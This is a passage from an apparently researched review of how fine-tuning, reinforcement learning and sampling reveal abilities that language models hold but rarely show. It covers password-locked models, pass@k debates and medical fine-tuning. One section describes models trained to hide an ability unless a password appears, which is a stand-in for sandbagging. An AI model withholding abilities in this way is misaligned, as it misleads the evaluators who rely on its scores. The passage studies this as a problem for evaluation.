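| Training steps | Suppressed, lower rate | Suppressed, higher rate | Never trained on twists |
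|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 44% | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 81% | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 81% | 75% | 81% |

All three started at the same level, but the two suppressed models improved sooner. The control eventually caught up, so a test at 3,000 steps would not have shown the difference. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 16 stories, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

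### Abilities behind a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tested how well fine-tuning measures a hidden ability. Like *The Elicitation Game*, it used models that show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Its models had about 7 billion parameters and imitated a much weaker model when the password was absent. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models without the password and compared the resulting scores with those the password would have produced. The tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining faults in programs and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

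On the three tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. The multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. A full solution shows a model much about the standard of answer required, whereas a choice among four letters provides at most two bits of information on average and is easy to memorise.

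Examples from one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. This worked completely in mathematics, while on MMLU it depended on the subject. But examples from a subject the team had never locked did little to unlock the rest.

Training on poor examples limited how much capability the locked models recovered, no matter how many examples there were. When the team trained them on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, they ended up better than Llama 7B but often scored far below their results with the password. A developer testing its most capable model may have only weaker models' answers to train on, and would then underestimate what the model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic used an earlier Claude's answers this way when it evaluated Claude 3.

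Fine-tuning on good examples also didn't fully recover the hidden ability to explain faults in programs. That ability came from reinforcement learning, and the locked model probably couldn't imitate the reference explanations well. When the examples came from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate, recovery was nearly complete on every task.

The team also tried reinforcement learning instead of examples. It recovered most of the ability to write programs and explain faults, provided the locked model's initial answers were good enough. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model that was very bad at maths, because there were too few right answers to reward. Li and Liu's formula for the odds of a right answer implies the same limit.

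These results don't allow a fair comparison between prompting and fine-tuning. The team trained the locked models to give weak answers to ordinary prompts and, on MMLU, even to prompts that included a correctly solved question. But it made no special effort to make them resist more elaborate prompts, and considers them a poor test of prompting methods. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can reveal an ability that ordinary prompts don't, but not how often this happens in models that haven't been locked.

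### Why a planted ability may be easier to recover

A natural failure to show an ability may depend on context in much more complicated ways than whether a password is present. Most of the locked models had learned their good answers from a strong model trained specifically for the task, so those answers may have been unusually easy to bring out. The weak model had also learned by imitating good answers, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point.

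The locks may also be easy to remove, since Greenblatt and colleagues added them by fine-tuning, which Jain and colleagues found often leaves abilities intact. Greenblatt's team tested this with 18-million-parameter models that applied a series of simple functions to four digits. Some models had the lock from the start of training, and others had it added afterwards. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, though still a small number.

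Recovery from one example is therefore close to a best case. An ordinary model may still have an ability that a few examples fail to bring out.

### Facts that a model never states

Tests of factual knowledge don't require planting an ability in the model. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct answer if it was missing, and gave every answer external and internal scores. The external scores used either the probability the model assigned to the answer or the model's response when asked whether the answer was right. The internal score came from a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity.

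They define knowledge of a fact as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. Gemma, one of the three models, gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Gemma's probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of the eight pairs, and the internal classifier did so in all eight.

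On average, internal knowledge was 40% higher than the best external measure. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 tries. The classifier may have gotten some of these right by luck, especially where there were few different wrong answers. But it had no training on the facts in the test, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Repeated sampling can therefore miss knowledge in ordinary models as well as in locked ones.

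This knowledge was hard to use. The models' most probable answers were right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the sample the classifier scored highest out of the 1,000 raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the samples, but only someone who already knows the answer can add it. Gekhman and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would make the models output these facts.

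### Fine-tuning on known and unknown facts

An earlier experiment, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), did use fine-tuning. The team first sorted facts into four grades by how reliably a version of Google's PaLM 2 recalled them, using the most probable answer and 16 random samples from each of ten different prompts per fact. They then fine-tuned the model on facts from all four grades in their natural proportions and tested it on other facts.

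| Grade | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of facts | Correct after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always right | 24% | 98.0% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes right | 23% | 67.6% |
| Weakly known | Only some random samples right | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | 1.8% |

Fine-tuning on question answering barely improved answers about unknown facts, but it helped with half-known ("maybe known") facts, depending on the training examples. Models fine-tuned on "maybe known" facts got 69.9% of other such facts right, compared with 60.1% for models fine-tuned on "highly known" facts. Neither group had trained on the tested facts, so the better examples must have improved how the models used knowledge they already had.

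The model could learn unknown facts if it trained on them directly, but it learned them much more slowly than known ones, and they did damage. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect on test accuracy, in percentage points, with a regression:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × known share − 8.3 × unknown share

Each share is the number of known or unknown examples the model has learned so far, divided by the size of the whole training set. If half the examples are known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% once the model has learned all the known ones, and 36.4% once it has learned the unknown ones too. When the team trained on a half-and-half mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training.

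This likely happened because the model learned to answer even when it didn't know. When the team replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know", the model declined about four in ten test questions, and its accuracy on the rest stayed at 61.8% however long it trained. The experiment tested only one model, on short answers, but *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports the same pattern. Fine-tuning on facts about new individuals quickly damaged what a model knew about the old ones, and mixing in old facts only partly prevented this. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a possible mechanism from earlier research, in which newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

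### Learning medical codes

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, measured how much partial knowledge speeds up learning. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 800 medical terms and their codes in a standard catalogue, such as HP:0001251 for "ataxia". They counted a term as partly known if the model gave the right code in at least one of 50 random samples before fine-tuning. Lucky guesses should be rare, because the catalogue has 18,961 entries.

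| | Partly known | No sign of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Average passes through the data before learning | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Learned after 20 passes | 98.4% | 69.7% |

In a regression that also included how common the terms and codes were, partial knowledge had the largest hazard ratio for fast learning. At any given point in training, the model was on average 2.72 times as likely to learn a partly known code as one it showed no sign of knowing. The hazard ratio for the number of diseases linked to a term was 2.42 per standard deviation. Because the two ratios use different units and their margins of error overlap, it is uncertain which predictor is stronger.

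The last column of the table matters just as much for the dispute over fine-tuning. The overall success rate was 71.9%, which implies that fewer than one term in ten was partly known. Most of the codes the model learned were therefore new to it, as far as 50 samples could show. It must have learned them from fine-tuning, because the codes are arbitrary and can't be worked out from general medical knowledge.

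The researchers used a second catalogue, of gene functions, to test whether the model could improve on codes without direct training. They trained it on 400 terms and followed 379 others that it had got wrong. Only 22 of these (5.8%) became correct at any point, and the model had partly known nearly all of those 22 beforehand. Of the 43 codes it had known at the start, 24 became wrong at least once. The model was about 90% less likely to lose a code at any given point if that code was included in the training.

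### Predicting abilities in larger models

If fine-tuning brings out an ability that prompting misses, it should also reveal that ability in smaller models. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this idea to forecast when scores would rise above chance. They worked with OpenLLaMA models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, saved at many points in training, and described each score with a bent line:

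score = floor + slope × max(threshold − loss, 0)

The score stays at its floor until the model's loss falls below a threshold, and then rises. Fine-tuning raised this threshold, so weaker models began to succeed. More fine-tuning examples raised it further. The forecast extrapolates this relationship down to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

Suppose scores start to rise at a loss of 2.1 after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, and at 2.0 after 500. If each tenfold cut in examples lowers this threshold by 0.1, it is 1.9 for 50 examples and 1.8 for five. A larger model with a five-example prompt should therefore begin to succeed when its loss reaches 1.8. Snell and colleagues fitted a curve rather than a straight line, but the reasoning is the same.

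They fitted the curve to the 3-billion-parameter model alone and checked it against the larger ones. The forecasts came within 0.1 nats of the true threshold on all four benchmarks. That margin is fairly loose, since the corrected scaling law predicts that loss falls by less than 0.1 nats when a model grows from 10 to 100 billion parameters on the same text. When they left out the later versions of the small model, they could still forecast across about a fourfold increase in training compute on MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K, but only about a twofold increase on the other two.

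The Llama 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the problems in a hard programming benchmark. Snell and colleagues also predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, if Meta kept using the same training data. Nobody has been able to check this prediction.

The model size at which an ability appears therefore depends on how testers elicit it, as well as on how they score it. Smaller models may already have the ability but be unable to show it when prompted, or they may be close to acquiring it and learn the rest through fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right, and their forecasts could succeed under either.

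Chance also limits such forecasts. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten training runs at each of several model sizes. Runs of the same size differed only in their random starting points, yet the same ability appeared at different times in different runs and never appeared in some runs of the smaller models. Larger models acquired abilities earlier on average, but a forecast from a single run may partly reflect its random starting point.

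### Giving every model the same preparation

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) fine-tuned 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on the same material before testing them. Without this fine-tuning, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones with the same training compute by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. With it, both gaps shrank to about half a point. Some older models that had scored at chance gained more than ten points, and the apparent jumps in ability gradually disappeared as the amount of fine-tuning grew.

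The improvement on MMLU looks mostly like elicitation. The models were prepared with about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, which would have taught the format much more thoroughly than the facts in MMLU. The team also rewrote two other benchmarks. Newer models had no clear advantage on these when the team compared the probabilities of the possible answers, but they did much better than older models when they had to choose from a lettered list. This supports the suspicion that the MMLU thresholds in Du and colleagues' work partly reflect learning to answer by letter.

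The mathematics result is harder to interpret. Those models trained on about 600,000 examples (200 million tokens), which is enough to teach a good deal of school mathematics. The rise in scores could therefore come from what the models learned from these examples or from knowledge they already had.

In a larger test, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks. Before fine-tuning, two benchmarks ranked a given pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time. When each model was fine-tuned for each benchmark before being tested on it, this rose to about 88%. For base models, perplexity before fine-tuning also predicted scores afterwards, although it was a poor predictor of scores without fine-tuning across model families. Perplexity may therefore be a better guide to what a model can do after suitable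 training than to what it does when prompted.

A model with lower loss could do well after fine-tuning because it already knows more or because it learns faster, and we can't tell which from these rankings. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found a similar improvement in agreement using reinforcement learning without any supervised training data. This gave the models much less opportunity to learn new abilities, so it is more likely that they already had abilities their prompted scores didn't reflect.

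## Does reasoning training add what repeated sampling would not find?

Much of language models' recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning with automatic checking, in which a program compares each final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. After this training, a model usually solves many more problems on its first try. Researchers disagree about whether it can solve new problems or has only become reliable at problems it used to solve occasionally. To find out, they give the original model hundreds or thousands of tries at each problem.

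### Calculating pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time will almost always fail an ordinary test. Over 256 tries, its chance of failing every time is 0.995^256, or about 28%, so its chance of at least one success is about 72%.

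Researchers don't know p and have to estimate pass@k from samples. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use a standard formula for this. They draw n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of those groups that contain no correct answer. Suppose 2 of 10 answers are correct. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 56 contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it would average out to the true value over many repetitions. The simpler formula gives 49% with the observed success rate of 20%, and its estimates are too low on average.

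A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, and which of two models scores higher can depend on k. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time before training, and afterward always solves six of them and never solves the other four.

| Tries per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 60% |

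The two curves cross at 18 tries. After training, the model is twelve times better on the first try, but it solves no new problems and can no longer solve four that it solved before. If the original model solves a problem within a practical number of tries, the ability was already within reach in Li and Liu's sense, and training only made it more dependable.

### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues compared four models with versions of the same models that had reasoning training, using six sets of mathematics problems. The four were Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The trained versions scored higher with few tries per problem, but the base models caught up at tens or hundreds of tries and then moved ahead. On the Minerva problems, for example, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher at 128 tries.

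Tests on programming and on math problems with pictures gave similar results, although those models had already learned to follow instructions before the reasoning training. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, reasoning training raised the first-try score from 23.8% to 28.1%. With 128 tries, the original model solved about 50% of the problems, while the trained model solved 42.8%.

The models also solved largely the same problems. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

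In a separate experiment, the team followed one training run of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested the model on 821 new problems from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the first-try improvement came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came afterwards. Stopping early would have kept nearly all the benefit with little loss in pass@256.

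The base model didn't always overtake the trained models within 256 tries. On the MATH500 problems, models trained with six different reinforcement learning methods all had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model, at 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%. These scores are all near the maximum, and one percentage point is only five problems, but they fit a tie better than a loss of ability.

The paper concludes that this kind of training "does not elicit novel reasoning abilities beyond the base model". On their project page, Yue and colleagues say more cautiously that they aren't claiming reinforcement learning can never do so, and that larger models and more training data might change the result.

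### Lucky guesses

Given enough tries, a model can reach a correct answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries. Base models give more varied answers than models trained for reasoning, so they may benefit more from lucky guesses.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to the hardest problems, which the models solved in fewer than 5% of tries. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after problems that were easy to guess were removed, the base model had a sound solution for five of six hard problems and the trained model for four of six. The programming results are further evidence against luck, because a guessed program would have to pass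 every test.

It isn't obvious how strict such a check should be. One of the two AIME solutions the paper prints as correct contains two arithmetic mistakes. The problem gives ownership counts for four items, and the task is to find how many residents own all four. The base model uses the right method, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later treats 437 + 468 as 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the mistakes cancel and the final answer, 73, is right. The solution is much better than a guess, but a strict examiner would reject it.

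Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, applied a stricter standard, counting a try as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reasoning training beat its base model at every number of tries (k) up to 1,024.

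The researchers checked the judge by hand and found it reliable, but it is itself a reasoning model and may give higher scores to solutions that spell out every step, as reasoning models' solutions do. The measure also counts incomplete reasoning as wrong, so a base model that skips a step gets no credit even if it could have supplied that step.

Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time, unsound reasoning does so 10% of the time, and 20% of tries are sound. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Sound tries score 0.64 above that on average and unsound ones 0.16 below, so training makes sound reasoning more common. The argument only works if some tries are sound to begin with, so it explains how training brings out good reasoning that is already there, but does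 little to explain how a model could acquire reasoning it never produces.

### Longer training

Another reply is that the training Yue and colleagues tested was too short, or too concentrated on subjects the base models already knew well. In a 2025 project called ProRL, NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it could solve problems the original model couldn't.

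*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), co-written by NVIDIA researchers, tested ProRL's models with 1,024 to 16,384 tries per problem, depending on the task. The table shows how many problems the second version of ProRL and its starting model each solved at least once.

| Solved by | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1,349 | 1,039 |
| Only the trained model | 9 | 39 |
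| Only the starting model | 62 | 113 |
| Neither | 127 | 666 |

After training, the model solved 48 problems it had not solved before and no longer solved 175 that it had. Chance alone would produce some gains and losses, since a model that solves a problem once in 5,000 tries may or may not solve it in a given test. Some of the 48 gains may therefore be luck. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't explain why there were more losses.

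The results varied greatly between puzzles. On one kind of graph colouring, where linked points must have different colours, training raised the first-try score from 12% to 96%, but the base model and the trained model both reached 100% with 2,048 tries. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% on the first try, compared with 4% for the base model, but after 1,024 tries the base model was ahead, with 40% to 30%. On three other kinds of puzzle, including graph colouring with 20 points, the first version of ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of tries shown.

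Those three puzzles are the best evidence for ProRL's claim. If the claim is right, there should also be more gains outside mathematics, and Wu and colleagues found that newly solved problems made up 3.6% of the trained model's successes on other tasks, compared with 0.7% in mathematics. So longer training probably did extend the model's abilities in a few places, but it mainly made existing abilities more reliable.

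The starting model had already been trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, which complicates the comparison. Some of its ability to solve problems by repeated sampling may have come from those solutions rather than from its original training on text.

NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains from longer training diminished after thousands of steps and that performance sometimes began to fall.

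### Controlling what the model has already seen

Outside researchers don't know exactly what text Qwen or Llama models were pretrained on, so they can't tell whether a newly solved problem needs a new method or one that appeared many times in that text. Some researchers avoid this by training small models from scratch on text they have chosen.

*Echo Chamber* (2025) used mixtures of public data containing several styles of solution. Reinforcement learning tended to make one of the existing styles dominant and suppress the others, much as Yue and colleagues' results would suggest. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial problems with precisely controlled difficulty. In that study, reinforcement learning raised pass@128, but only when the original training had left room for improvement and the practice problems were just beyond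 what the model could do reliably.

These results suggest that Yue and colleagues and their critics could both be right about the models they tested. Training on problems that are too easy mostly makes a model produce its existing solutions more often, while training on slightly harder ones can extend what it solves. However, the artificial problems combine a few known operations, so they may not test the ability to find an unfamiliar idea in real mathematics.

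### Why training misses what the model never samples

The most common training methods explain why difficulty matters so much. They compare the attempts at one problem with each other, using this formula:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards and advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model solves a problem once in 200 tries on average, a batch of 16 attempts will all fail 92% of the time.

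Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome this obstacle with help from a stronger model. They gave a model 256 tries at each practice problem to find those it solved rarely or never. They then fine-tuned it on the stronger model's solutions to 20 of these problems and trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning. They ran the whole procedure three times.

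Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the original models. Reinforcement learning without the solutions lowered it by 0.5 points. Two of the three tests were AIME exams with only 30 questions each, where guessing also helps, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

It is unclear whether those 60 or so solutions taught the models something new. The sampling test suggests they did, because the models solved problems they had previously failed 256 times in a row. But 60 solutions can't cover the mathematics in hundreds of test problems. The stronger model was told to check its work and explore several approaches, and the smaller models may have picked up those habits and applied them to mathematics they already knew.

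Wu and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained one Qwen model in two ways on the same set of problems. On Minerva, the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 40.8% of problems on the first try, compared with 36.0% for the version fine-tuned on worked solutions. With 256 tries, the fine-tuned version solved more, 66.9% compared with 55.2%.

### A thousand examples, or none

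If reasoning ability is mostly there before fine-tuning, a small set of examples should bring it out. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 problems, using solutions written by one of Google's reasoning models. The Qwen model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from about 27% to 50%. The researchers had selected the 1,000 problems from a collection of 59,000, and training on the whole collection was hardly better.

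A model needs far more than a thousand examples to learn mathematics from scratch, so the Qwen model must have known most of the mathematics already. But the solutions were a few thousand tokens each, or several million in total, which is enough to teach useful techniques as well as a habit of working step by step. The result is therefore good evidence that the model already had the knowledge, but weaker evidence that it already had the skill to use it.

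Training with rewards that carry little or no information is a cleaner test. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues in which models improved even when the rewards were noisy or spurious. A reward that doesn't depend on the right answer can't teach a model mathematics, so any improvement from such rewards must come from abilities the model already had.

In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du kept the model's parameters fixed and changed only how they drew answers from it. If the model gives a complete answer probability p, their method aims to draw that answer with probability proportional to p^4. An answer that was twice as likely as another would then be 16 times as likely as that other answer.

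This is different from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. The first has a 40% probability and leads to a single good ending. The second has a 60% probability and leads to ten different endings, each with an overall probability of 6%. Sharpening only the choice of beginning, by the same power, selects the second beginning 84% of the time. Sharpening complete answers selects the first beginning more than 99% of the time, because its one ending is far more probable than any of the other ten.

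Nobody can list all possible answers to calculate these probabilities, so the method revises a draft instead. It picks a random point in the draft, has the model rewrite everything after that point, and accepts or rejects the new version based on the probability the model assigns to each version. The method is slow because it repeats this many times, but it requires no training, examples or answer key.

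On MATH500, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored about 50% with ordinary sampling, 75% with this method and 79% after reinforcement learning. On a programming test, the method did slightly better than reinforcement learning.

This is stronger evidence of hidden ability than a high pass@k, which counts a problem as solved even if only one of hundreds of answers is right and finding it takes an answer key. In the persuasion experiments, a small Llama model wrote several replies, and a separately trained reward model was needed to choose among them. Here the base model's own probabilities were enough to favour the right answers. But the evidence is limited to problems where the right answer is already fairly probable, because sharpening makes improbable answers even rarer.

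### From no successes to 67%

The same two researchers and a colleague later published a method that does change the parameters. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, begin with an expert's solution, which may be worded in a way the model would never use, and revise it in four steps:

1. Cut the solution at a random point.
2. Show the model the expert's solution and have it write a new ending in its own words.
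3. Keep the new version if the model, without seeing the expert's solution, would find it more probable than the old one.
4. Repeat several times, then fine-tune the model on the result.

The experiment used 1,800 chemistry questions for training and 600 for testing, on tasks such as balancing equations and calculating molecular weights. GPT-5 wrote the expert solutions.

| Fine-tuning | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | Olmo 3 (7 billion) |
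|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 32.8% |
| Expert solutions as written | 61.8% | 56.7% |
| Revised solutions | 66.0% | 58.3% |

The Qwen model scored only 57.3% after fine-tuning on solutions revised to suit Olmo. The chemistry was nearly the same, so much of the 8.7-point difference must come from how well the wording suited the model. A poor score after fine-tuning may therefore mean that the model had trouble learning from the examples, rather than that it lacked the ability.

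Karan and colleagues then compared Olmo's pass@k before and after training. The trained model stayed well ahead up to the largest k they tested. Its success rates reached 67.2% and 53.1% on some questions that the original model never answered correctly in that many attempts. The researchers conclude that the trained model has fundamentally stronger capabilities.

Luck can't explain changes this large, but the original model may still have had a small chance of success. The paper doesn't state the largest k, the number of tries per question. The two percentages equal 43/64 and 34/64, which suggests 64 tries, although a multiple of 64 would also fit. If it was 64, a model that solves a question 2% of the time would have a 27% chance of failing all 64 tries. Among 50 such questions, it would fail every try on about 14.

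The AceReason-Nemotron paper reported that its model, after reasoning training, solved four AIME problems that the starting model had failed in 64 tries. When Yue and colleagues gave the starting model more tries, it solved three of the problems within 1,024 and the fourth after 5,120.

The type of question also matters. Some of the chemistry questions have four options, and random guessing would almost never miss the right one 64 times in a row. A model that misses every time must be strongly biased toward a wrong option or fail to give a readable answer. In the first case, training may have corrected that bias, which is a modest kind of learning. On the equation questions, the model must put its answer on one line and keep the substances in their original order, so it could balance an equation correctly and still fail. The paper doesn't report which kinds of question the model improved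 on most.

GPT-5's 1,800 solutions may also have contained chemistry that Olmo didn't know, and Olmo quite likely learned some of it during training. The jump from zero to 67.2% is good evidence that training made a large practical difference, but it doesn't settle whether the ability was new. Running the original model 10,000 times on the same questions would help, especially with a few solved examples in the prompt to rule out problems with the format.

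### How much a run of failures rules out

If a model fails every attempt, we can infer only an upper bound on its success rate. The table shows this bound at 95% confidence.

| Tries, all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 16,384 | 0.018% |

On their project page, Yue and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might find a solution that the model samples with a probability of one in 10,000 or 100,000, but almost certainly not one in ten billion. A test with 1,024 tries can't distinguish these cases, because the model will probably fail every time in all of them. The test therefore can't show whether the model could learn the solution through reinforcement learning or would need training examples that contain it.

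The ceiling also applies only to the prompt and decoding rule used in the test. Yue and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which keeps just enough of the most probable tokens to reach a total probability of 95% and drops the rest. Suppose the right method starts with a token that has a probability of 4%, and more probable tokens make up the other 96%. The rule drops the 4% token, so the solution will never appear, however many samples are drawn. Without the rule, the model would start with that token about once in 25 tries. Changing the prompt can have an equally large effect, as it did with the password-locked models.

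"Never sampled" means the success rate was too low to detect under the conditions tested. Whether such a rare ability is useful depends on whether the user can check the answers. A programmer with reliable tests can run a model 10,000 times and keep the one program that works, but a patient asking about a drug dose gets one answer and has no way to check it.

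## Fine-tuning for a field: medicine, finance, chess and literature

Developers also fine-tune models for whole fields, and often report that the specialised model beats general ones. These comparisons are evidence about hidden ability only if they isolate the effect of the extra training, and many don't. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) checked how developers had evaluated nine earlier medical models. Developers of three hadn't compared the medical model with the general model it came from, and no developers had tested whether the difference could be due to chance.

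### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison has four requirements:

1. Both versions come from the same base model and differ only in the training under test.
2. Each version gets its own prompt, chosen with equal care.
3. Neither version has trained on the test questions.
4. The test has enough questions to tell a real gain from chance.

The choice of prompt can create a false gain. Jeong and colleagues combined 11 question layouts with 10 sets of worked examples, for 110 possible prompts per model. If a model's score varies between such prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the 110 will score about 7.6 points above the average. If a researcher picks the best prompt for the medical model and reuses it for the base model, where it may be no better than average, the medical model could lead by that much even if the two are equally good. Even trivial details can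 matter. For one pair of models, the layouts that worked best differed mainly in the symbols around the words "Question" and "Answer".

Detecting small gains also requires long tests. Suppose only the first of two models is right on 11% of a test's questions, and only the second is right on 9%, a difference of 2 points in accuracy. With 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 2.8 points either way, so the result could be chance. A test needs about 3,900 questions to detect this difference 80% of the time. One medical picture test that Jeong and colleagues used has 25 questions in each subject, which makes the margin more than 17 points.

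### Medical models against their own base models

Jeong and colleagues applied these rules to ten medical language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Most had been trained further on research articles from PubMed, a database of medical literature, and some also on medical questions and answers. The tests covered medical knowledge, mainly through exam questions, and the interpretation of doctors' notes about patients. A medical model won a test if it did significantly better than its base model and lost if it did significantly worse.

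| Test | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no worked examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge, three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Patient notes, no worked examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Patient notes, three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge, both models fine-tuned on the task | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Patient notes, both models fine-tuned on the task | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

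With prompting alone, the medical training made models worse more often than it made them better. The team then repeated the comparison unfairly, choosing prompts to suit only the medical models and ignoring statistical uncertainty. The medical models' share of wins in the first row rose from 9.0% to 74.2%.

Some of the losses occurred because the models wrote freely and an answer in the wrong format counted as wrong. When the team restricted answers to the option letters, losses in the first row fell from 34.8% to 14.6% and wins rose to 16.9%. Many of the medical models had apparently retained their medical knowledge but become worse at giving answers in the right format.

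Gains from training in how to answer can also be mistaken for medical skill. Clinical-Camel, a medical version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, beat its base model on 87.5% of the tests on patient notes when the prompt had no worked examples. Clinical-Camel's extra training included conversations, while the base model had no training in following instructions and may often have failed to answer properly. With three examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel won none of the tests. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the tests with examples left out the longest notes, on which Clinical-Camel had done especially well. Med42-v1, another medical version of the same base model, still won two-thirds of the tests with examples.

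The last two rows of the table best show what the medical models learned from medical text, because both models in each comparison had learned how to answer through fine-tuning on the task. The medical models never lost on medical knowledge, but their average lead was only 1.6 points. On patient notes they nearly always tied. Models built on the newer Llama 3 tended to win less often than those built on Llama 2, as one would expect if newer base models already have more medical knowledge.

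These results cover open models from 2023 and 2024, tested on questions with fixed answers. A tie also doesn't prove two models are equal, especially on a short test. But medical training added much less to these models than their developers' own comparisons had suggested.

### Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4

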